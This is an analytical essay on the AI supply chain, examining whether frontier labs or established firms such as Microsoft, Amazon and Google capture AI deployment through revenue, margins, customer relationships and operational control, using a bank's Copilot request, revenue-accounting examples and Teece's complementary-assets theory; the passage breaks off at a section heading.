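# Whether Established Firms or Frontier Labs Capture AI Deployment, and Who Holds Leverage over Safety

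## The companies between an AI model and its user

The AI supply chain is the network of organisations that build AI systems and bring them into use. It runs from chipmakers to the office worker who types a question into an assistant. Very few businesses train an advanced model. Most pay to use one, commonly in a product from one company, with the model trained by a second and running on the computers of a third.

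Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, tried to chart the whole network. They gathered more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs, and used a language model to extract who supplies, funds, owns or partners with whom. The resulting map covers about 9,700 organisations. It is most detailed around the 36 model developers where the search started, and it leaves out private deals. Many organisations occupy several positions at once, and some links run in circles, as when one firm's investment in a second returns to it through a third, so the word "chain" fits the path from one model to one user better than it fits the whole network.

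### The links

Nvidia and AMD design the specialised chips that AI models run on. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them with machines from the Dutch firm ASML, and cloud companies and others install the chips in data centres.

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains models at or near the limit of current capability. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time until the model is good at predicting enormous quantities of text. The finished weights are a very large file. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model or train it further, including to remove its refusals to help with dangerous requests. Frontier labs guard their best weights closely, for both safety and commercial reasons. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights.

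Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference, and every request uses chip time. Models are also stateless, meaning they store no prompts or answers, according to Microsoft's documentation for its Azure cloud service. Another program therefore has to include in each new request any earlier conversation or file contents the model needs, and much of the business of deploying AI consists of deciding what to send.

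Cloud providers rent out computing and host software. The three largest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. They are hard to place in the chain because they deal with the labs in several ways. For example, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with AWS through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), a report on the lab's stock-market filing. AWS also sells Anthropic's models to its own customers, and Amazon is an investor in Anthropic.

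Labs and clouds sell inference through an application programming interface (API), a network address where another company's program sends text in an agreed format and receives the model's output. The seller usually charges by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long.

Enterprise software vendors, such as Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow, sell business applications that now call AI models through APIs. The vendor's code around the model, called the harness, supplies it with instructions, tools, memory and permissions. A vendor can in principle switch its harness to another lab's model at any time, but an application that developers have built around one model's quirks can be expensive to move. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes this form of lock-in.

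With enough tools and permissions, the combination of model and harness becomes an agent. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that, unlike an ordinary chatbot, an agent chooses how to pursue a goal set by a person, calls on tools or other AI systems along the way, and acts directly on the outside world, for instance by making a payment. One example is Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which the company says uses Anthropic's models to carry out tasks across Outlook, Teams, Word and Excel.

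Many customers also pay a consultancy or integrator to connect the software to their own data and procedures. The labs have started doing this work themselves. The market-research firm Forrester reports in *Introducing Frontier AI Model Platforms* that OpenAI and Anthropic have launched billion-dollar ventures that place their own engineers with customers.

The last organisation in the chain is the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. The European Union's AI Act uses the word in nearly this sense, for a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Reed and colleagues, however, reserve "deployer" for the firms in the middle that adapt a model to a purpose. They call a bank that uses the result a "professional user", whereas under the Act's definition the bank is the deployer.

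### One request, there and back

Suppose an employee of a British bank gets an email from an unhappy customer. She opens Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant that Microsoft sells as an add-on to its office software, and asks it to draft a reply.

Before her one-line request reaches a model, Copilot searches the bank's own mail, chats and documents for relevant material and adds it to the request, a step Microsoft calls grounding. It can reach only what the employee herself has permission to open. Here it might add the customer's earlier emails and the bank's complaints policy, making the request several pages long. The expanded request is still inside Microsoft's service at this point.

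Microsoft's software then combines the request with Microsoft's system prompt, which the employee never sees. According to Voitanos, a training company for Microsoft developers, this prompt tells the model what it may and may not do.

Since September 2026, Copilot users have been able to choose between Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol or let Copilot choose for them, according to the technology blogger rquickenden (2026) in *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot*. The choice depends first on what the bank's administrator allows, which is often whatever Microsoft has set by default. Microsoft switched Claude on by default for most commercial customers in January 2026 but left it off in the European Union and the UK. The UK default changes to "on" from 9 December 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*.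 The bank's administrator can still disable Anthropic's models, but Copilot Cowork and some other features don't work without them.

Now the inference itself, which can happen in three places.

- Ordinarily Copilot uses an OpenAI model that Microsoft hosts on Azure. OpenAI trained the model, but Microsoft runs it, and according to Microsoft the data does not leave the company.
- If the request goes to Claude, Anthropic runs the model. The text leaves Azure for servers that Anthropic operates in Amazon's or Google's data centres, mostly in the United States, as Berry (2026), in *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic's Claude*, reported in June. Berry is an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, a firm that advises Microsoft's customers. For customers in the EU and its close trading partners, Microsoft has promised to keep this processing within Europe by the end of 2026, as Lamanna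 (2026), in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, announced for the company. That promise doesn't extend to the UK.
- Since June 2026 some Copilot requests can also go to OpenAI's own infrastructure. In August it was still unclear how the model menu would distinguish these from the Microsoft-run versions, according to Berry (2026), in *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot's Risk Profile*.

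A lab that runs the model for Copilot acts as Microsoft's subprocessor, a contractor that handles the customer's data on Microsoft's behalf and may use it only to provide that service. Microsoft's terms govern the arrangement, and the bank needs no separate agreement with Anthropic or OpenAI.

The draft then goes back to Copilot, which may look up more of the bank's data and applies its own security, privacy and "responsible AI" checks, according to Microsoft. The employee reads the draft, edits it and emails it to the customer. Her exchange with Copilot stays in her chat history.

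The bank pays only Microsoft, for Copilot licences that include Claude at no extra charge. Whatever the labs earn from the request comes from Microsoft. Berry expects Microsoft to add charges for usage as the cost of the models rises.

No one in the chain has all the relevant information. Reed and colleagues, whose research project Microsoft funded, point out that a developer knows its model's limitations and typical failures but not the uses customers will find for it, while the user knows the use and may never hear about the failures. In the bank's case, Anthropic knows a great deal about how Claude fails and nothing about the bank's complaints procedure.

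### Other ways to get a model

The bank could get its draft by several other routes, and each one changes who does what.

| Route | Who runs the model | Who writes the standing instructions | Who outside the bank handles the text | Whom the bank pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot with an OpenAI model on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Copilot with Claude | Anthropic | Microsoft | Microsoft and Anthropic | Microsoft |
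| The bank's own assistant, with Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | The bank | AWS, plus the lab for certain models | AWS |
| The bank's own assistant, on Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | The bank | Anthropic | AWS, as billing agent |
| The bank's own assistant, direct from a lab | The lab | The bank | The lab | The lab |
| Open-weight model on the bank's machines | The bank | The bank | Nobody | Suppliers of hardware and support |
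| Google's assistant in Google's office software | Google | Google | Google | Google |

A purchasing department could easily confuse the services in the two AWS rows. Bedrock is AWS's own service for running other companies' models. According to AWS's *Data protection*, after a lab delivers a model, AWS copies it into accounts that AWS staff operate, and the lab has no access to those accounts, to the logs or to what customers write. For certain models, however, AWS requires customers to accept a setting that lets it keep their text and share it with the lab. Claude Platform on AWS is charged to the same AWS account, but Anthropic runs the model and processes the text, while AWS handles login and billing. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* recommends Bedrock for organisations that need AWS to be the only company processing their data.

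Microsoft sells Claude through Foundry, Azure's catalogue for developers, and collects the money through its marketplace, but Anthropic always operates the model, either on Azure's machines or on its own infrastructure. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists the newest and strongest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, only in the version that runs on Anthropic's infrastructure. Azure's machines contain Nvidia chips, so an answer produced on them involves four companies even without a separate software vendor: Nvidia, Microsoft, Anthropic and the customer that built the application.

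Buying directly from the lab looks like the simplest arrangement. The bank opens an account, its own programmers write the harness, and the lab runs the model, sees the text and sends the invoice. A customer worried about confidentiality can ask for zero data retention, a contract term under which the lab doesn't store prompts or outputs after processing a request. But the bank has to build, or pay someone else to build, everything Copilot did automatically, such as finding the old emails and applying each employee's permissions.

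An open-weight model takes the lab out of the transaction. The bank downloads the weights and runs them on its own hardware. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) describes one such set-up, in which an integrator installs a self-contained machine on the premises. No outside company sees the text or can switch the model off, and the developer can't recall the file or correct a flaw in copies already downloaded. Many businesses, though, would rather rent an open-weight model by the request, and Microsoft's catalogue includes one such service, from the inference company Fireworks AI. In that case the host runs the model and handles the text.

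Google is the clearest example of a company that fills most of the chain by itself. It designs its own AI chips, trains the Gemini models, runs one of the three big clouds and sells office software, including Gmail and Google Docs, with Gemini built in. If the bank used Gmail, the employee's request could go from her screen to the model and back without leaving Google. Google also sells rivals' models on its cloud, including Claude, and holds a $10 billion option on Anthropic's shares. Forrester calls companies that both develop frontier models and sell other companies' models "dual-path" vendors. Microsoft has been moving the same way, and its own models are due to be added to Copilot alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

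### Who captures deployment, and whom outsiders must influence

This makes it unclear who is winning. The contest is partly between the frontier labs and the incumbents, firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and SAP that had an established business and customer base before generative AI. Which of them is capturing deployment, whether measured by revenue, profit, customer relationships or day-to-day control of the model? And which companies do regulators, auditors and safety researchers therefore need to influence to change how AI is built and used? The bank in the example pays its licence fee to a company that cannot retrain Claude, and it has no contract with Anthropic, which can.

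## What it means to capture AI deployment

A company can capture deployment in at least four senses, and it can have one without the others. Microsoft bills the British bank, but Anthropic runs the model whenever Copilot passes a request to Claude, so either company could fairly claim to have won the bank's business.

- Revenue: the money from AI use that a company records as its own sales. The figure depends on accounting choices as well as on what customers pay.
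- Margin: the share of revenue that a company keeps after its costs. Gross margin subtracts only the cost of delivering the product. Operating margin also subtracts research, staff, marketing and other running costs, so for a lab it takes in the cost of training models. Neither counts gains on investments, such as the rise in value of Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic.
- Customer relationship: the company that has it holds the contract with the deployer, sets the price, collects the payment and is well placed to sell the deployer something else. Two companies can split these roles.
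- Operational control: the power to run the model, set its safeguards, see its traffic and cut off access. Companies can split this too.

A firm can lead in revenue while its margin is negative. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's at $4.6 billion, just over a third of that. But OpenAI's costs were $34 billion, so it lost about $1.60 for every dollar of sales. The OpenAI figures come from *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a Cape Fear Advisors research newsletter that interprets accounts the journalist Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified. Close to half of OpenAI's costs went to Microsoft, its largest computing supplier, which was also selling OpenAI's models.

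### A $100 sale through a cloud marketplace

Suppose a business spends $100 on Claude through a cloud marketplace, where a cloud provider sells other firms' products and adds the charges to the customer's cloud bill. The cloud provider keeps a cut and Anthropic gets the rest.

When a customer spends $100 on Anthropic's models through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. Accountants call this gross reporting. Under net reporting, a lab records only its own share. OpenAI does this for certain partner sales, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios).

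In 2025 the cut was about 16 cents per dollar. Reuters had obtained a confidential draft of Anthropic's stock-market filing and calculated that the lab paid about $351 million in distribution fees on $2.16 billion of sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds, as 龙 relates in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. At that rate the $100 sale looks like this:

| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
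|---|---|---|
| Revenue the lab records | $100 | $84 |
| Cloud's cut, recorded as an expense | $16 | None |
| Left for the lab's other costs | $84 | $84 |

The lab keeps the same amount of money whether it reports revenue gross or net, but its margin changes. If the sale costs the lab another $60, it keeps $24, which is 24% of gross revenue and 29% of net revenue. Gross reporting therefore makes a lab's revenue look bigger and its margin look thinner.

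The choice depends on which company is the "principal" that provides the service to the customer, rather than an agent that arranges the sale. Anthropic regards itself as the principal because it sets the price and is responsible for delivery. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026), a note from the research firm Futurum, reports that OpenAI regards Microsoft as the principal when a customer buys OpenAI's models through Azure. US accounting rules permit both positions.

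OpenAI has nevertheless told investors and employees that Anthropic's gross method of counting revenue inflates its sales by billions of dollars, 龙 reports. That doesn't fit 2025, when the two clouds' cut was about $351 million, but it is plausible for 2026, when Anthropic's sales were much larger. Anthropic kept the gross method in its public filing (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, First Read*).

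Patience estimates that OpenAI records about $20 of every $100 a cloud partner sells. Accounting alone can't explain the gap between that and Anthropic's $84, so the underlying deals must differ too. For example, Microsoft runs the OpenAI models it sells on Azure and presumably pays for the computing out of the $80 it keeps.

The accounting method has a large effect on the headline numbers. In September 2026 Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was $70 billion. On OpenAI's own method it was $50 billion. Mills reports that the higher figure came from material for investors, who wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's. If OpenAI does keep about a fifth of partner sales, the $20 billion gap implies that partners sell roughly $25 billion of its services a year, of which OpenAI records $5 billion.

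A gap that size can change which lab appears to be ahead. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Multiplied by four, that is $68 billion a year, which looks like a lead of more than a third over OpenAI's $50 billion. On the gross method, the two labs are about level, with $68 billion for Anthropic and $70 billion for OpenAI. On the net method, Anthropic leads by perhaps $57 billion to $50 billion, if partners took the same share of its revenue as they did in the first half of the year. These comparisons are rough. Anthropic was growing quickly, so its annualised revenue at the end of September was probably higher than four times the quarter's total.

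The 16-cent figure also seems out of date. *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic's fees to channel partners, the companies that sell or help to sell its models, rose by $2.7 billion year on year in the first half of 2026. If a little under half of revenue came through the clouds, the fees come to about 33 to 35 cents per marketplace dollar. This is an upper estimate, because some of the fees may have gone to partners other than cloud providers. However, a broker's note summarised in 中财网's *Anthropic业绩爆发式增长 模型降本加速AI商业化落地* (2026) puts the clouds' share at about 40%.

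Haranas describes this expense line as excluding Anthropic's spending on cloud providers. That probably refers to the computing bill, since Reuters and Patience both include the cloud providers' cut of sales in the line. The reason for the increase is also unclear. Anthropic's filing links future changes in the line partly to its distribution terms and partly to the cost of delivering the service, so the cut may pay for some of the computing as well as the sale.

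### After the computing bill

Computing is a much larger cost than the cloud provider's cut. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, about 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue (Franzen 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). That spending covers both training and inference, and Anthropic's description doesn't separate the two, so these figures don't show how much it spent answering customers' requests.

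Still, the averages give a sense of scale. If a cloud takes $33 of a $100 marketplace sale and computing takes $55, Anthropic has $12 left for staff, marketing and everything else, compared with $45 on a direct sale. The real difference may be smaller, because the cloud's cut may already cover some of the cost of running the model, which this calculation would then count twice.

Much of the computing money goes to the same companies that sell the model. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computing to Anthropic under contracts with minimum payments. On the averages above, as much as $88 of the $100 would go to cloud providers and other computing suppliers, so a lab can record the whole sale and pass most of the money on. The $88 isn't profit for the suppliers, since they have to buy chips, buildings and electricity.

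It also means the companies' revenues overlap. The customer's $100 appears in Anthropic's sales, and whatever Anthropic then spends with AWS appears again in Amazon's. Anyone who adds up the revenue of labs and clouds to work out each side's market share will count some dollars twice.

A lab's margin can swing a lot from one quarter to the next, partly because it has to buy computing in advance. Anthropic owes minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. When its sales grow into capacity it has already reserved, costs shrink as a share of revenue. Its computing bill fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 48% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 58%, or $9.9 billion, in the third quarter (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). About half of the third-quarter bill was for short-term capacity, which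 costs Anthropic considerably more than capacity under its multi-year contracts.

As a result, an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter (8% of revenue) became an operating loss of $567 million in the third (3% of revenue). Anthropic blamed the loss partly on a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for its donation-matching programme, according to Rijo. Without that charge it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss is weak evidence that selling models had become unprofitable.

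### Sales that are hard to classify

In one kind of marketplace sale, Anthropic signs the contract with the customer but the cloud provider sends the bill. At the end of 2025 customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of it. Anthropic warned in its draft filing that a dispute or delay in collection could hurt its cash flow even where it had its own contract with the customer, 龙 reports. The cloud providers can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms.

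In this arrangement, Anthropic holds the contract and sets the price, while the cloud collects the payment. Whichever company the customer would find harder to leave has the stronger hold. The cloud can offer another model on the same bill if the customer tires of Claude, and Anthropic can sell Claude directly or through another cloud if the customer wants to switch providers. The contract may not commit the customer to much. Usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and much of its revenue comes without long-term commitments, according to Franzen.

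Two sales that look alike in the accounts can differ in who runs the model. AWS runs Claude on Bedrock, where Anthropic usually can't see the usage, whereas Anthropic itself runs Claude Platform on AWS. A principal in the accounting sense is responsible to the customer for delivering the service, but it need not run the computers or have access to the traffic. Anthropic could therefore record the $100 of revenue without being able to spot a customer misusing the model.

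An office assistant raises a different problem, because the user may never learn which model answered. Forrester predicts in *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* that Claude may appear in the platforms companies already use, whether or not they choose it. This has already happened to some extent with Copilot, where Microsoft may run one of the bank employee's requests and Anthropic may run the next.

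Microsoft has the customer relationship throughout, since the bank's only contract is with Microsoft. Operational control has to be judged request by request. When Claude answers, Anthropic can refuse or cut off requests, while Microsoft still controls the instructions and the final checks.

Revenue is the hardest part to assign. Microsoft records the whole Copilot licence as its own sales, and the bank's bill doesn't show how much of the fee pays for the model. Anthropic's customer is Microsoft. Anthropic reports more than 1,900 customers that each brought in at least $1 million over twelve months, and a software vendor would presumably count as one of them even if thousands of deployers used Claude through its product. Two customers, unnamed in the draft filing, each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If either is a vendor, that revenue is evidence of strong demand for the model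 but says very little about who has the relationship with the people using it.

Google is both a frontier lab and an established firm, so it doesn't fit the contest between the two. When Gemini drafts an email in Gmail, Google has the revenue, the customer relationship and operational control, and there is no payment between a lab and a vendor for outsiders to examine. But Google is only the cloud provider when a customer buys Claude on Google Cloud.

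Google Cloud's results combine income from these roles. Its revenue grew 82% year on year to $24.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and its operating margin rose over a year from 17.8% to 32.9%, according to *Anthropic，撑起AI下半场* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The revenue includes sales of Google's own models, computing rented to other labs, office software and ordinary hosting unrelated to AI.

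Google Cloud's margin is far better than Anthropic's, but the two aren't directly comparable. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports the cost of developing its general-purpose models separately from Google Cloud, whereas Anthropic's operating result includes the full cost of training Claude. It makes sense to put Google in its own category, because otherwise the answer to whether labs or incumbents are winning could depend on which group Google is counted in.

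### What the published figures measure

Company filings are the best evidence on revenue and margin, but one filing can support very different claims. In unaudited figures for the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $693 million, a net loss of $80.7 billion, and an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, which excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. About $72.4 billion of the net loss came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and other financing, mainly because the company had become more valuable, as Franzen explains. The operating loss is the most useful of the three figures for judging who is capturing deployment.

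Figures from before a filing are less reliable. In June, Patience relayed that Anthropic had projected to investors a second-quarter operating profit of $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion. Anthropic later reported an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion.

Annualised revenue, or "run rate", is more up to date than a filing but easier to misread. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter post from the research organisation Epoch AI, put the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI at $105 billion in August. It also cited an estimate by the research group Exponential View that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion. The labs' figure is just over half of that estimate, but the fraction isn't a clean measure of what labs capture, because the $105 billion appears to include the cloud providers' cut of Anthropic's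 sales and exclude the partners' share of OpenAI's.

The company that leads in usage may not lead in spending. In July 2026 Anthropic earned more from tokens than any competitor, with higher prices and lower volume, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic is the 'Apple of AI'*. Spending is the better measure for studying profits, but volume is a better guide to whose model's flaws reach the most people. The number of users would be better still, since a single coding agent can consume as many tokens as a large number of office workers.

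Official business surveys avoid the accounting problem by asking firms about AI directly. The US Census Bureau, for example, regularly asks a sample of businesses whether they use it. These surveys track the spread of AI well, but they mostly count firms rather than spending, and they don't usually ask which lab, cloud provider or vendor received the money. Respondents may also not realise that software their firm has had for years now contains a language model.

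Investors survey companies about which AI suppliers they use, but some of these investors have a stake in the results. Menlo Ventures, which publishes one such survey, has invested in Anthropic. The results also depend on how the questions are worded. A manager who buys Copilot might name Microsoft or OpenAI as the firm's AI supplier and leave out Anthropic, even if Claude is writing many of the drafts.

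None of these measures covers operational control. Evidence of who has that control comes from contracts, technical documentation and software settings, and it can shift even if the customer pays the same. For example, once Microsoft turns Claude on by default in the UK, Anthropic may start running some of the bank's requests, but the price of the bank's Copilot licences will stay the same.

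## What decides how the gains are shared

The cloud providers' cut of a Claude sale may have doubled between 2025 and the first half of 2026. According to a general economic theory that predates language models by decades, how inventors and sellers divide profits depends on how easily rivals can copy the invention and on who owns the other things needed to make money from it.

### Copying and complementary assets

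David Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his 1986 paper, starts with the CAT scanner. The British company EMI, better known for records and films, developed the scanner from the work of its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield and introduced it in the United States in 1973. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead to a rival, Technicare, and General Electric soon overtook them both. In 1979 Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize, and the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by another company.

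Rivals could take a scanner apart and copy its essential features, despite EMI's patents. Hospitals also needed a lot of training and servicing to use such a sophisticated machine. EMI couldn't supply these, while General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had a reputation for reliability.

Teece defines complementary assets as whatever an innovation needs, beyond the know-how itself, to earn money, such as training and servicing. Some are generic, such as the ordinary factory equipment used to make running shoes, and an innovator can get them from many suppliers. Others are specialised, meaning that the innovation depends on that particular asset, the asset depends on the innovation, or both. Mazda's rotary engine and the special repair shops that serviced it, for instance, depended on each other.

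Teece's predictions, somewhat simplified, look like this:

| | Many firms can supply the assets | Few firms own the assets |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to copy | The innovator does well and can simply license or contract | The innovator usually does well, but contracts are risky, so it should consider building or buying the assets |
| Easy to copy | Imitators with lower costs catch up | The owners of the assets can take most of the profit, in rare cases all of it |

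Contracts are risky in the top right-hand case because one or both sides must make investments that become worthless if the relationship breaks down. In the bottom right-hand case, a partner may also copy the technology and start to compete. Microsoft's plan to add its own models to Copilot would also turn a partner of OpenAI and Anthropic into a competitor, even if it copied nothing from them.

Timing matters too. While firms are still competing over what a product should be, complementary assets such as factories and distributors count for little. Once one design wins, competition shifts to price and volume, and access to those assets becomes critical. It's debatable which stage AI has reached. Nearly all language models share a basic design, the transformer, but the products built on them are still changing quickly.

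### Applying the theory to AI

*Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2024) applies Teece's theory to generative AI. It argues that patents do little to protect a model, partly because Google researchers described the transformer publicly in 2017. Labs rely instead on keeping their weights and training data secret, and on know-how that engineers pick up on the job.

Secrecy can fail suddenly. In early 2023 Meta began giving approved applicants access to its language model Llama, and about a week later the weights appeared on the internet forum 4chan. By the end of that year, Llama or its direct descendants were the basis for 30% of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups. But the leak doesn't seem to have slowed the adoption of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

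Azoulay and his co-authors therefore expect complementary assets, more than secrecy, to keep the market concentrated among a few firms. They list six: computing power, the capacity to run models for customers, safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, non-public training data, and user feedback that improves the model.

This is weaker support for established firms than it first appears, because the "incumbents" in *Old Moats for New Models* are the companies that control leading models, including OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Google. The paper predicts that these companies will confine newcomers to building applications, much as smartphone makers did. It doesn't settle whether a lab or an established software vendor such as SAP would capture more of the gains, and most of the six assets are more useful for building and running models than for selling them to a bank.

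### The case for incumbents

The argument that established firms will take most of the profit needs three premises:

1. Rival labs' models become interchangeable.
2. Distribution, customer data and trust stay scarce.
3. Incumbents own them.

If all three hold, AI belongs in the bottom right-hand corner of Teece's table.

#### Are models interchangeable?

The best data come from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which studies Azure and OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets developers reach hundreds of models through one connection. Three of the paper's four authors have positions at Microsoft or Amazon.

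Open-weight models cost almost 90% less than closed models (those available only from the developer or its partners) with the same benchmark score, yet closed models handled between 55% and 75% of OpenRouter's traffic during 2025. Buyers therefore don't seem to treat the two as interchangeable. The benchmarks may miss real differences in quality. Alternatively, buyers may be paying for a trusted brand, privacy or customer support, in which case the labs already have some of the trust that the case for incumbents attributes to established firms.

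The gap is even wider in revenue. According to Mozilla figures quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*, open models do about a third of the world's AI work and collect about 4% of the revenue. That implies closed models earn roughly 12 times as much for the same amount of work, so most of the money comes from work that has not become a commodity. Mozilla campaigns for open source, and a firm that runs an open model on its own machines may pay nobody for it, so the true gap in value is probably smaller.

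Economic theory predicts a split of this kind. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes a model in which customers who get little value from AI move to cheap open models while those who get a lot stay with premium ones. The premium seller's best response is to cut prices for customers in the middle. On OpenRouter in late 2025, developers similarly chose much stronger models for programming than for translation, for which they paid an average of 17 cents per million input tokens.

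Developers on OpenRouter switch between labs and models. Anthropic's share of traffic peaked at about half in early 2025, Google had just over 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI took share from both after releasing a cheap coding model in August. None of the ten most-used models in December had been on the market in February.

But some of the turnover is between models from the same lab. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, and other labs' models were barely affected. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from observing traffic for a few weeks around the launch rather than from a controlled experiment.

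The evidence on using several models at once is harder to interpret. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms still sent over 90% of their usage to a single model. Nearly all of this usage was of OpenAI's models, the only widely used ones on Azure at the time, so it is weak evidence about switching between labs. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models, which is to be expected because OpenRouter is designed to make this easy.

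Neither source covers a bank choosing an office assistant, and the data stop in 2025. A 2026 journal version of the larger study, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, uses only OpenRouter data and reports the same rapid turnover and large price gaps. Firms also used falling prices to move to more capable models, according to a passage from the journal version in asator's German blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

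So models seem fairly easy to swap, at least for developers, but they aren't equally good. Easy switching therefore rewards whichever lab is ahead at the time. It would favour established firms much more if models became similarly good at demanding work too.

#### Are the other assets scarce, and do incumbents own them?

In some respects, distributors look replaceable. Anthropic sells through all three big cloud providers as well as directly, and a closed model usually costs the same wherever a customer buys it. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to contracts that require uniform prices. A cloud provider that can't charge the customer more has to take its cut from the lab's share.

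If Anthropic could replace any one cloud with another, the clouds' cut should be small, and it shouldn't have risen. It probably rose because customers can't switch clouds as easily as Anthropic can. A bank that keeps its data on AWS, and whose security team has already approved AWS, may not open an Azure account just to use Claude. Each cloud would then be close to the only convenient route to its own customers, even though there are three clouds. Another possible explanation is that some of the fee pays for running the model, in which case the increase is weaker evidence of bargaining power.

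Customer data is scarce, but the customer generally owns it. The British bank's emails belong to the bank, even though Microsoft stores them and manages who can open them. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) gives the example of a healthcare provider that uses its own treatment records to adapt a general model. The vendor's advantage is that the data is already in its system, so the customer doesn't have to connect it to another one.

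Habit and pricing add to this advantage. Korinek and Vipra note that flat subscription fees discourage people from signing up with several AI providers, because a second subscription costs the same however little they use it. This helps the provider a customer already subscribes to, which is Microsoft at the bank and OpenAI wherever employees already pay for ChatGPT.

It's also unclear whether anyone owns the most important assets yet. The 2026 journal article, in a passage reproduced in asator's *KI ist anders*, describes the applications that turn models into usable products as "in their infancy" except in a few industries. Azoulay and colleagues allow that these assets may not exist yet and that companies not yet founded could end up controlling them. This is the weakest part of the case for incumbents, because a large customer base helps a firm build those applications but doesn't guarantee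 success.

### A bargaining example

Suppose a lab and a seller, which could be a cloud provider or a software vendor, can make a joint profit of 100 by working together. Each has a fallback, the profit it would make without the deal. The lab could sell directly or through somebody else, and the seller could offer another lab's model. A standard textbook assumption is that each side gets its fallback and they split the rest evenly:

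Lab's share = lab's fallback + ½ × (100 − lab's fallback − seller's fallback)

If the total is 100 and the fallbacks are worth 60 to the lab and 20 to the seller, 20 is left to split. Splitting it evenly gives the lab 70 and the seller 30.

| Situation | Lab's fallback | Seller's fallback | Left to split | Lab gets | Seller gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's model is clearly the best | 60 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 30 |
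| The seller finds a better second supplier | 60 | 30 | 10 | 65 | 35 |
| Models converge and the fallbacks swap | 20 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 70 |

In the last row, the lab loses 40 because rivals have caught up, even though its model may be as good as ever and the customer may pay the same price. The seller can now easily replace the lab, and so can the customers the lab would have approached directly.

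The middle row shows why a seller would want a second supplier even if it rarely used one. The seller gains 5 because its threat to leave is more credible. This gives Microsoft a reason to offer both Claude and GPT in Copilot, regardless of user demand. Labs can strengthen their bargaining position in the same way by selling through several clouds.

Each side's share rises by half a point for every point added to its fallback, so both have an incentive to invest in alternatives they hope never to use. If the fallbacks add up to more than 100, no deal can benefit both sides. For example, a lab that could make 60 alone and a vendor that could make 50 with its own model should not partner.

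The numbers are invented, and real fallbacks are hard to observe. The clouds' 16% or 33% cut is a share of the price, but the 100 here is profit after costs, so the two can't be compared directly. The even split is also an assumption, and a lab with large computing bills due might accept worse terms than a seller that can wait.

### The case for labs

The case for labs amounts to reasons why their fallbacks will stay high, or why they won't need the seller at all.

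#### A lasting lead

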